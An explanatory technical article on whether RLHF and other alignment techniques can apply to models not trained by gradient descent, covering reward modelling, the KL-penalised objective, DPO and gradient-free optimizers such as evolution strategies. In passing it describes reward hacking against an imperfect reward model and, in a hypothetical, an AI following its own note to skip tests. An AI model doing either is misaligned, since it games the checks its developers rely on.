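# Whether RLHF and related alignment methods apply to models not trained by gradient descent

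## How RLHF turns human judgements into behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT, uses people's judgements of an AI system's outputs to shape its behaviour. People compare two outputs and pick the better one, a program learns to predict their picks, and developers adjust the system until that program scores its outputs highly. RLHF suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary.

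RLHF turns human judgements into a target and, as a separate step, adjusts a system towards that target. Descriptions of RLHF usually present gradient descent as the method of adjustment, because the systems are nearly always neural networks, which usually learn that way. But gradient descent cannot adjust every system, because a developer may have no access to the inside of a model, or the system may be a program with nothing in it to differentiate. Whether RLHF is useful in such cases depends on what remains of it without gradient descent.

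### Parameters, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. To produce a reply, the model draws one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The function's output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training is the search for good values for these parameters.

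Gradient descent trains a model by making small corrections to its parameters. For example, a model with a single parameter w might predict 3w where the right answer is 12. At w = 2 the prediction is 6 and the squared error is 36. The derivative of that error with respect to w is −36, so raising w slightly will lower the error. A step of one hundredth of the derivative's size takes w to 2.36, and the error drops to about 24. Repeated steps bring w close to 4. A real network needs a derivative for every parameter, and backpropagation computes them all exactly in one backward pass through the network. Estimating them by changing each parameter separately and measuring the error would take a separate run of the network for each parameter.

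Pretraining applies this procedure to a huge body of text, with the error measuring how badly the model predicted the next word. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. In the RLHF Book (2026), Nathan Lambert gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. This further training is called fine-tuning. It starts from the pretrained values of the parameters and adjusts them using a smaller and more selective signal. RLHF is one of several kinds of fine-tuning.

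### From comparisons to a reward

The modern form of RLHF goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which they preferred. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback, although a reward for backflips would be hard to write by hand.

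Comparisons alone do not give a learning system much to work with, since each one concerns only the two items in it. RLHF therefore turns them into a score that applies to any output. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every output y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring the first of two outputs is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

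The predicted chance that a person prefers one option over another depends only on the difference between the two options' scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the formula means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the actual choice. This is 0.31 if the preferred output scored 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scored 1 point lower. In RLHF the scores come from a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced to output a single number. Using a model is a convenience, and the formula works just as well with a plain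 table of numbers, such as Elo ratings.

The formula for fitting rewards to human comparisons makes the fairly strong assumption that one number can represent the quality of each output. Such numbers cannot represent a group whose majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and they treat people who disagree as a single judge. The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when the gap in quality is large. Real people still do, so Christiano and colleagues adjusted it by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

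*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established the usual RLHF procedure for language models with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies each, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the resulting 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Finally, the fine-tuned model generated replies to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the parameters to favour replies with higher scores. Evaluators preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

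The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' preferences predicted those of the other contractors with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. So a reward model predicted a contractor's preferences about as well as another contractor would. Ouyang and colleagues say explicitly that the procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with human values more broadly.

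### Reward minus distance

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains the problem with training a model only to maximise reward. If one reply has the highest reward, the best policy (the reinforcement learning term for a system's way of choosing outputs) gives that reply every time. The model then collapses onto a single text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice the reward model is also imperfect, and a model trained hard enough to maximise reward will find outputs that the reward model overrates, which is one form of reward hacking.

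RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model as it stood before preference tuning. With π for the tuned model and π_ref for the reference model, the quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and the tuned model's replies. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over the tuned model's replies, of the logarithm of the tuned model's probability for a reply divided by the reference model's, and it is zero when the models agree exactly. The number β controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps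 the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the replies.

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a gradient-based method that limits how far each update can move the model. The researchers had seen performance fall on some standard language tests, so they added a third term to the main models' objective that rewarded them for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. The discussion below covers only the two-term objective, which is the common core.

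### The best answer names no optimizer

Mathematicians can solve this objective with pen and paper. Among all possible ways of distributing probability over replies, exactly one scores highest:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In RLHF, the target probability of a reply is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z, the total of these products over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to one.

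| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

Reply C goes from least likely to most likely, but the other two replies keep some probability. The unchanged model scores 0.70 on the objective. Giving reply C every time gets the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 1.61, so it scores only 0.39, less than the unchanged model. The distribution in the last column scores 1.03. A β of 0.5 would have put about 80% on reply C, and a β of 10 would have barely changed the probabilities.

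Substituting the formula for π* into the objective gives β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the tuned model, π. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far π is from π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. Maximizing reward under the penalty therefore means bringing π as close as possible to π*, which the reward model, the reference model and β determine before tuning starts.

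The formula contains no derivative or weight update. In the toy case, one can reach the target distribution without changing the model. One draws a reply from the reference model, keeps it with probability 0.14 if it is A, 0.37 if it is B and always if it is C, and otherwise draws again. The accepted replies follow the distribution in the last column of the table exactly.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They see it as a fundamental advantage that this reading separates choosing the target behaviour from approximating it. A developer can fail at either step, by training a model that precisely matches the wrong target or one that doesn't match the right target.

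*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the separation to tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments. The method runs several attempts by a frozen language model in parallel, and at chosen steps drops the attempts with poor prospects and duplicates the promising ones. With enough parallel attempts and an exact forecast of future reward, the sample converges on the closed-form optimum. Given enough computation at run time, the method beat GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. The result is stronger evidence about the objective than about gradient-free learning or human feedback, because a small helper model that forecasts reward still learns by gradient descent and the rewards come from the test environments.

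The closed form has limits. Z is a sum over every possible reply, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments there are 10^500 replies of 100 fragments, so nobody computes Z directly. A given network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Real tuning runs stop short of the optimum, and where they stop may well depend on the optimizer. The objective also assumes that the system assigns probabilities to its outputs. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, its KL divergence from its earlier version is either zero or infinite, so another measure of distance has to replace it.

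### Two variations on the pipeline

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which inverts the closed form to express the reward in terms of the best model. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between tuned and reference probability, plus a term that is the same for all replies to a prompt. That term cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only differences in reward. In the example above, the log ratios for replies C and A are 0.97 and −1.03, and they differ by 2, which equals the gap in reward. DPO can therefore fit the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, though it still uses gradient descent. *FestDPO* (2026), which adapts the method to few-step generators, restates the result that DPO and the penalized objective have the same best policy under Bradley-Terry. However, as the survey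 *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, DPO learns only from preference data, whereas policy-gradient methods such as PPO accept any reward, including an automatic check of whether an answer is correct.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback based on about ten principles written in plain language. A model first used the principles to criticise and revise its own harmful replies, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of replies against the principles to produce the harmlessness labels, while humans still provided the labels for helpfulness. As in standard RLHF, the researchers then trained a preference model and used it for reinforcement learning. Anthropic, the company where this work was done, says that its Claude models now use a much longer constitution to produce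 training data, including rankings of possible responses.

### Four parts that can vary separately

These methods differ in where the judgements come from, what objective they build from those judgements, which optimizer they use, and what system they adjust.

| Work | Source of the judgements | Objective | Optimizer | System being adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors comparing clips | Learned reward | Policy gradients | Networks that play games and move robots |
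| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors ranking replies | Learned reward minus KL penalty, plus a pretraining term | PPO | GPT-3 |
| Bai and colleagues | Written principles applied by a model; people for helpfulness | Learned preference score | Reinforcement learning | A language model |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Human comparisons | Reward minus KL penalty, rewritten as a loss on pairs | Gradient descent without reinforcement learning | A language model |
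| Hwang and colleagues | Reward from the environment | Reward minus KL penalty | Sampling and selection | A frozen language model and what surrounds it |

Christiano and colleagues already treated the optimizer as replaceable. They wrote that, given a reward model, one can use "any RL algorithm that is appropriate for the domain". They chose policy gradients for a practical reason: these methods cope well with a reward that keeps changing as people add comparisons. A different method might suit a different system. The optimizer and the reward model still depend on each other, though. A reward model is accurate only near the outputs that people have judged, so an optimizer that moves further from those outputs needs a tighter penalty or new judgements.

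## What it means for a model not to be trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent requires numbers to adjust, a score that changes smoothly as they change, and a way to compute the derivative. Systems trained without it can lack any of these. A language model tuned by trial and error is still a network with weights, so RLHF needs only a different optimizer. A route planner may have no weights to tune, in which case human feedback would have to change the objective it minimizes.

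### Five kinds of system

The smallest departure from gradient descent keeps an ordinary network but adjusts its weights with a zeroth-order method, which uses only the scores of candidates. In the earlier one-parameter example (a prediction of 3w where the right answer is 12), the derivative at w = 2 was −36. Measuring the error at w = 2.1 (32.49) and at w = 1.9 (39.69), then dividing the difference by 0.2, gives the same value without computing a derivative. Evolution strategies (ES) do something similar with all the weights at once. They score randomly perturbed copies of the network and move the weights towards the perturbations that scored well. Cognizant AI Lab's *How Evolution Strategies Can Train Better AI Models from Worse Candidates* (2026) describes fine-tuning language models with billions of parameters this way, using only 30 copies per step.

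Zeroth-order methods also work where ordinary gradient steps fail. To save memory, developers often store a finished model's weights as small whole numbers. Cognizant AI Lab's *Quantized Evolution Strategies* (2026) explains that many useful gradient steps are smaller than half the gap between neighbouring values, so they round to zero and leave the weight unchanged. The lab's method searches over the whole-number weights directly.

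Other networks learn by local rules, which adjust each layer or connection using information available at that point in the network. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Adamson (2025) tested one such method, Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, on images of handwritten digits. Each image has a label encoded in its border pixels. Images with the correct label are positive examples, and images with a wrong label are negative ones. Each layer has a score called goodness, the sum of its units' squared activities. Training adjusts the layer's weights to push goodness above a threshold on positive examples and below it on negative ones, with no signal coming back from later layers. Training within each layer still follows the derivative of goodness, so the algorithm avoids backpropagation through the network but still uses gradient descent.

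Preferred and rejected replies could in principle serve as the positive and negative examples in forward-forward training. But Adamson found that the method had mostly been applied to image classifiers, and that research on large forward-forward models was lacking. In Adamson's 300 training runs, on networks of 2 to 32 layers, deeper layers improved later than shallow ones.

Reward-modulated synaptic rules, which are inspired by the brain, are further from gradient descent. Each connection keeps a trace of recent activity at its two ends, and a reward signal broadcast to the whole network strengthens or weakens the recently active connections. A reward model could supply that signal, but because every connection receives the same number, it carries little information about how much each one contributed to the result. Developers using brain-like hardware do not have to use these rules. *Gradient-Free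 Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies ES to networks whose neurons communicate in all-or-nothing pulses.

Some programs have no continuous parameters. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics using several hundred if-then rules. A programmer can replace an "and" in a rule with an "or", but nothing lies halfway between the two, so there is no derivative to follow. Improving such a system means rewriting it, by hand or with an automatic search that mutates programs and keeps those that score well.

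Planners choose actions by searching through possible consequences and comparing them on an explicit score. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched millions of positions per second and rated them with an evaluation function that its engineers had largely tuned by hand. Changing that function changed how the machine played without any retraining.

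Hybrid systems combine these parts, usually around a gradient-trained network. For example, Agentic Monte Carlo, described in the previous section, applies a fixed selection rule to the output of gradient-trained networks. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proposes a closer combination as future work: using ES to train a network together with symbolic modules for memory or calculation that derivatives cannot pass through.

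### Borderline cases

Suppose a gradient-trained language model writes notes to itself and reads them before each task. A note that the tests are slow and can be skipped will change what the system does without changing any weight. Gradient descent trained the model, but it did not produce this behaviour. So "trained by gradient descent" describes a change in behaviour more clearly than it describes a whole system. This matters for RLHF, because another round might make the model less likely to follow such notes but would leave the note in memory.

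A model's weights can also come from a mix of gradient descent and other methods. In November 2026, MIT researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. According to Thomas's *Une IA modifie directement Qwen*, Astra changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total, using examples and the results of up to 50 trials. The small model's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Most of the gain came from stopping a fault that made the model repeat itself until it ran out of space, and the same approach brought no comparable general gain on another small model, Gemma 3 270M. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, thinks Astra's ability probably came from training on earlier experiments by people. The edited model is still almost entirely a product of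 gradient descent, but Astra's edits caused its most obvious change in behaviour.

A network can also learn by gradient descent without backpropagation running through all of it. *Diffusion blocks*, a method from the research company Sakana AI, divides a network into blocks and trains each one independently to move the representation a little closer to the target. Sakana AI reports performance competitive with end-to-end training on five architectures, using a fraction of the memory. Calling such a network "not trained by backpropagation" would be misleading, since derivatives can still guide the learning inside each block.

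### How far training without backpropagation has come

Fine-tuning is an easier test for a zeroth-order method than pretraining, which starts from random weights and gets harder as the network grows. When one trial perturbs every weight, the change in score combines the effects of all the perturbations. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) quantify this problem in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding*. A network ten times larger needs about ten times as many trials per update for the same relative accuracy, and each trial takes about ten times as much computation, so an update takes about a hundred times as much.

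#### EGGROLL

EGGROLL, the method that Sarkar and colleagues introduced, makes each trial much cheaper. Most of a network's weights sit in large matrices, and plain ES draws a separate random matrix of the same size for every perturbed copy. EGGROLL instead builds the perturbation E of an m × n matrix from two thin random matrices, A and B:

$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}} A B^{\top}$$

Here A has m rows, B has n rows, and both have r columns. With r = 1, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers, while plain ES needs almost 17 million. The copies can also share most of their computation, because the large multiplication of a layer's input by the weight matrix is the same for every copy, and each copy adds only a small correction of its own. The update is the average of the perturbations, each multiplied by its score. Each perturbation is very simple, but the average of many can change the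 whole matrix.

For models with billions of parameters and large populations, Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold increase in training speed over plain ES. The simplification seems to lose little, as Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that at a width of 4,096 the thin perturbations add only 0.098% to the sampling variance, assuming the score is locally close to linear. Sarkar and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild conditions and with small enough perturbations, the expected EGGROLL update approaches the ordinary derivative as the number of parameters grows. EGGROLL then estimates by sampling the same derivative that backpropagation computes exactly.

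Fine-tuning with EGGROLL brought a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model to 35% accuracy on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 13% to 30% after 12 hours on 32 GPUs. RWKV-7 suits the method because its recurrent design leaves more memory free for running many copies. On Qwen models, which are transformers like most current language models, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO. All of these models had already been pretrained.

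To test pretraining, Sarkar and colleagues designed a six-layer recurrent network that stores its weights as 8-bit integers and predicts text one character at a time. With 1,048,576 perturbed copies per update, it reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer with the same number and width of layers, trained by backpropagation, reached 3.58. But the recurrent network's run took around 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a weak baseline. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adapt the step size for each parameter.

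Chaubard and colleagues found EGGROLL less effective in their own pretraining comparison. They divided a model of 8.44 million parameters into two parts that learn independently from different clusters of data, so that noise from perturbing one part does not obscure the score of the other. After about 150 GPU-hours, the divided model had an error of 1.76 nats per byte. Undivided models had errors of 2.00 to 2.11 with a standard zeroth-order method and 2.21 with EGGROLL. However, the two parts of the divided model cannot learn shared representations.

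#### Dust

*Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a transformer's activations, the intermediate values that the network computes as it processes text, instead of perturbing most of its weights. The noise is different at every token (a word or word fragment), so a single forward pass over a text of several thousand tokens tests several thousand perturbations. The method then scores each perturbation by how much it lowered the prediction error, with different scoring rules for different types of layer. The average of the perturbations, weighted by these scores, estimates how a layer's output should change. Because that output depends on the layer's input and weights in a known way, the method can convert this estimate into a weight update.

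The largest model that Dahal and colleagues mention has 243 million parameters. They compared Dust's estimated gradients with those of backpropagation on up to 1 billion tokens, and the estimates stayed well aligned with the true gradients at every scale they tested. For most population sizes, the 243-million-parameter model also outperformed a model 120 times smaller, which seems to conflict with the scaling problem that Chaubard and colleagues describe. The conflict may be smaller because their calculation counts perturbed weights, and a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights but only 4,096 output activations per token.

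Dahal and colleagues call Dust the first zeroth-order method to compete with backpropagation at pretraining transformers, and say it does better in several settings. They also say coming close to backpropagation takes "substantially more compute". Their best-known efficiency claim compares Dust with EGGROLL, not with backpropagation. They put Dust's advantage at 1,000 to 10,000 times from 1 million tokens upwards, "based on our extrapolations". The comparison uses a transformer version of EGGROLL rather than the recurrent network that Sarkar and colleagues designed for it. Q Labs' *Noise* (2026), a public competition from the same lab, repeats the figure without labelling it an extrapolation.

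Entrants in the competition train a 37.7-million-parameter model on 10 million tokens without a backward pass. With SGD, Dust matched backpropagation, but with AdamW it reached a loss of 4.167, compared with 3.769 for backpropagation with Adam. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing evenly among about 65 and 43 tokens, respectively.

Within ten days, entrants had lowered the loss to 3.676, better than backpropagation with Adam, though Q Labs says backpropagation still did better when it used the winning entry's optimizer. They also cut the time to reach a loss of 4.2 from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds. But most of the records refined earlier entries for one small model and dataset, and Q Labs expects larger scales to require more fundamental changes.

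#### Frontier models

No developer has publicly reported pretraining a frontier model without backpropagation. Q Labs, which is trying to replace backpropagation, says backpropagation is the only algorithm of its kind that trains modern networks. Frontier developers publish few details of their training, so an unannounced exception is possible, but the public results make one unlikely. Even Llama 3.1 405B, which is no longer a frontier model, has about 1,700 times as many parameters as the largest Dust model.

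Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026) reports that the start-up Adaption Labs, which raised the money from investors, plans to explore "gradient-free learning", among other ideas. For now, the realistic case to consider for alignment is a language model pretrained with backpropagation and then modified by another method.

### What each system offers an aligner

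A reward model can score the outputs of any of these systems, but the systems differ in what a developer can do with the scores.

| System | Output probabilities | Adjustable parameters | Readable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tuned by a zeroth-order method | Yes, for a language model | All the weights | No |
| Network with local learning rules | Depends on the design | Weights, through each layer's or connection's own rule | No |
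| Program or rule system | Usually none | Few or none | Yes |
| Planner with an explicit cost | Only if it chooses at random among plans | The cost and its weightings | The cost, and often the search |
| Hybrid | From some parts | In some parts | In some parts |

RLHF's KL penalty requires output probabilities. A language model produces these whichever optimizer trains it, and *EA4LLM* (2025) uses the log-probabilities of tokens as the score for evolution strategies. For a rule system that gives a single fixed answer to each input, a developer could instead count the test cases on which the answer has changed. Harmless rewordings and dangerous reversals would count equally unless someone weights the cases.

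Feedback can train a model's adjustable parameters only if it reaches them. In a forward-forward network, a score for the final output is not passed back to the early layers, so a developer would have to turn it into positive and negative examples for each layer.

If a model's code is readable, a developer may be able to edit it directly instead of optimizing it. A doctor who disagreed with one of MYCIN's recommendations could find the responsible rule and change it, which nobody can do reliably with a large network. Direct editing gets harder as programs grow, and code that has been through thousands of automatic mutations may be nearly as hard to follow as a table of weights. In a hybrid, it works only for the readable parts. A developer can inspect the rule that lets a language model use a tool, but not the weights that determine what the model does with the tool.

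## Which alignment techniques need gradients, and what for

RLHF on a language model uses derivatives, output probabilities, smoothly adjustable weights and a model that has already learned from a great deal of human text. Because these features usually occur together, it is easy to attribute an effect to the wrong one. The systems described above have only some of them, so a developer who lacks one may still have the others.

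### Four kinds of dependence

A technique needs gradients if it requires calculating how a small change in each weight would change the score. It needs output probabilities if its formulas include the probability of the system producing a given output, as RLHF's KL penalty does.

In a smooth parameter space, small changes to the parameters mostly have small effects on behaviour. This doesn't require computable derivatives. Evolution strategies never differentiate the network, but they average the perturbations that scored well, which only helps if similar parameters produce similar behaviour. Programs can lack this smoothness, since swapping "less than" for "greater than" can reverse every decision.

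Finally, a technique can depend on a pretrained model that already represents human concepts. If a language model's internal activity already separates polite replies from rude ones, a few thousand judgements are needed only to pick out that distinction. A network that starts from random weights also has to learn the distinction itself from those judgements.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), an early follow-up to the Atari work of Christiano and colleagues, replaced the policy-gradient learner with DQN. DQN estimates the future reward of each possible action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. It still uses weight derivatives, but its update uses no action probabilities, and the network had no pretraining on human text. With 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations, DQN scored 1,600 on the driving game Enduro, where the policy-gradient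 learner had scored 0 with 5,500 comparisons. On Beamrider, DQN scored 3,000 and the policy-gradient learner 10,000, and on Pong the two were level. So human comparisons can train a learner without output probabilities, though how well this works varies a lot from game to game.

### The reward never had to be differentiable

PPO and GRPO follow the derivative of the expected reward. It may seem that the reward must therefore have a derivative, which would rule out a person's verdict or a test that a program either passes or fails. A short identity shows otherwise:

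$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\,\big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, π_θ(y) for the probability of output y under those weights, r(y) for the reward for y, and ∇ for the derivative with respect to every weight. The expected reward is the sum of π_θ(y)r(y) over all outputs. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the derivative of the expected reward is the sum of r(y)∇π_θ(y). Since ∇log π_θ(y) = ∇π_θ(y)/π_θ(y), we can replace ∇π_θ(y) with π_θ(y)∇log π_θ(y). The derivative is then the average of r(y)∇log π_θ(y) over the system's own outputs, which a developer can estimate by sampling.

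The three-reply example from the first section shows how this works. Replies A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Suppose each reply has one adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. For C's number, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.8 if the system draws C and −0.2 if it draws anything else. Multiplying by the reward gives 0 for A, −0.2 for B and 1.6 for C. The average of these, weighted by probability, is 0.26, so raising C's number raises the expected reward. The calculation uses each reply's reward but not how that reward would change if the reply were slightly different.

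The reward enters only as a number attached to a finished output, and *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that it does not even have to be continuous. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) lists aligning a language model among the uses of this estimator for that reason. RLHF trains a separate neural network to supply the reward because this reduces the human interaction required. Christiano and colleagues estimated the reduction at roughly three orders of magnitude, since the learner could train against the reward model instead of a person.

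The policy is more constrained. According to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), the estimator requires a distribution that is easy to sample from and differentiable in its parameters. Changing a parameter must also not change which outputs are possible. For example, suppose a system draws a number uniformly between 0 and θ, and the reward is that number. The average reward is θ/2, so the true derivative is 1/2, but the estimator gives −1/2 and would push θ the wrong way. Language models ordinarily avoid this problem because they give every token some probability, but a rule with a threshold that determines which outputs can occur may not.

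The other drawback is noise. In the example, single draws give 0, −0.2 or 1.6 as estimates of 0.26. Subtracting the average reward, 0.7, before multiplying changes these to 0.14, −0.06 and 1.04. The estimates still average 0.26, because the derivative of the log-probability averages to zero, but their variance falls by about two thirds. GRPO does something similar when it compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. The main alternative, differentiating through the reward itself, is often less noisy, but it needs a differentiable reward and outputs that vary continuously, and text does not vary continuously.

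The identity also explains how evolution strategies avoid backpropagation. They draw the weights at random, usually from a normal distribution, and apply the same formula to that draw. Only the distribution has to be differentiable, and its derivative is simple algebra, so the network can contain non-differentiable symbolic modules.

### An audit of the techniques

In the table below, "needed" means that a derivative is part of the technique itself. "Convenience" means that derivatives reduce the computation required, often enormously, but another search method could be used to optimize for the same target. These classifications are based on how each technique works, not on whether anyone has made a gradient-free version practical.

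| Technique | What it does | Gradients | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains a system to imitate example answers | Convenience | Examples; output probabilities for the usual loss |
| Reward-model fitting | Learns to predict human comparisons | Convenience, inside the reward model only | Comparisons and, for language, a pretrained model |
| PPO and GRPO | Adjust a system towards higher reward | Needed for the update, not for the goal | Output probabilities |
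| DPO | Fits a system directly to comparisons | Convenience | Output probabilities |
| AI feedback | Has a model make the judgements | Not needed | A judge that understands the principles |
| Deliberative alignment | Trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers | Convenience | A model that can already read and reason |
| Adversarial training | Finds inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains against them | Convenience | A supply of attacks |
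| Unlearning | Removes particular knowledge or abilities | Convenience in a network, not needed where the knowledge is a readable entry | A test of whether the knowledge is gone |
| Influence functions | Estimate how each training example affected the model | Needed | A training loss near its minimum |
| Gradient-based attribution | Estimates which parts of an input produced an output | Needed | Inputs in numerical form |
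| Linear probes | Detect a concept as a weighted sum of internal activations | Not needed | Access to the activations; labelled examples |
| Behavioural evaluation | Tests what the system does | Not needed | Good test cases |
| Output classifiers | Flag or block bad outputs | Not needed in the system they guard | Labelled examples |

PPO is a rule for taking gradient steps, so a version without gradients would be a different algorithm. The objective it optimizes doesn't require gradients, as the closed form in the first section showed. DPO, by contrast, is defined by its loss, which a zeroth-order method could lower. For each comparison, the loss is computed from four probabilities, those of the preferred and rejected replies under the tuned and reference models. But neither DPO nor the KL penalty works for a rule system that always gives one answer.

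Reward models don't always need gradients. In 1929, Ernst Zermelo published a procedure for ranking chess players that finds the Bradley-Terry scores for a fixed list of items from the pairings and the number of wins. Its updates use no derivatives. Gradients are the practical choice when the scores must come from a large network that can generalise to outputs nobody has compared.

Deliberative alignment requires a model that can read its rules, which is a bigger obstacle than the need for gradients. Another optimizer could in principle train a model with rewards for applying the rules well, but a route planner has no component that could read them, however it is trained. AI feedback is easier to apply to such a system because only the judge has to read the rules, and the judge can be a separate system.

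Adversarial training can use gradients to help find attacks, by showing which changes to an input would most increase the bad behaviour, and to repair the model afterwards. People or another model can also look for attacks by trial and error, but usually less thoroughly. A system without derivatives may therefore appear robust because the search was weak, so evaluators ought to be more cautious about a test that finds no attacks.

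Whether unlearning requires gradients depends largely on how a system stores knowledge. In a rule system, a programmer can delete the relevant rule. A neural network spreads knowledge over many weights, and developers usually use gradients to choose which weights to change. In a hybrid system, deleting a fact from the memory store may not be enough, because the attached language model may also encode it.

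Influence functions and gradient-based attribution are the two techniques that need derivatives. They require a differentiable model, but it doesn't have to be trained by gradient descent. Attribution therefore works on a network tuned by evolution strategies, since anyone can run backpropagation through it. Influence functions suit such models less well. They estimate how the minimum of a loss summed over training examples would shift if one example counted for slightly more, and their derivation assumes that the weights sit at that minimum. If another model has edited the weights directly, as GPT-6 Astra did with Qwen, there may be no such minimum. Both techniques have slower substitutes that work on any system. Retraining without an example can replace influence functions, and deleting part of the input and running the system again can replace gradient-based attribution.

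Probes and output classifiers are small learned models that developers often fit by gradient descent, but the system under study need not have been trained that way. A linear probe can also be fit without gradient descent, using ordinary least squares, which solves a set of equations directly. A rule system has no activations to probe, but its variables are usually readable.

### How much of RLHF rests on pretraining

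Most of the techniques in the table could do without gradients, at a price. Pretraining may be harder to replace.

RLHF began without pretraining. Christiano and colleagues trained networks from random weights, and 700 human comparisons per task were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took 900. For Atari games they used 5,500, with mixed results. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. These numbers are small, but the environments were simple, and the true rewards in the robotics tasks depended in simple ways on quantities such as distance and speed. Practice was also easy to provide in simulation. An agent that learned to keep level with other cars in Enduro needed about 1,300 comparisons to learn the goal and 4 million frames of play to learn the skill.

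Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model. They asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a passage. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model produced descriptive writing that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Using 20,000 choices made hardly any difference. Training models to summarize took 60,000 choices, and these models mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

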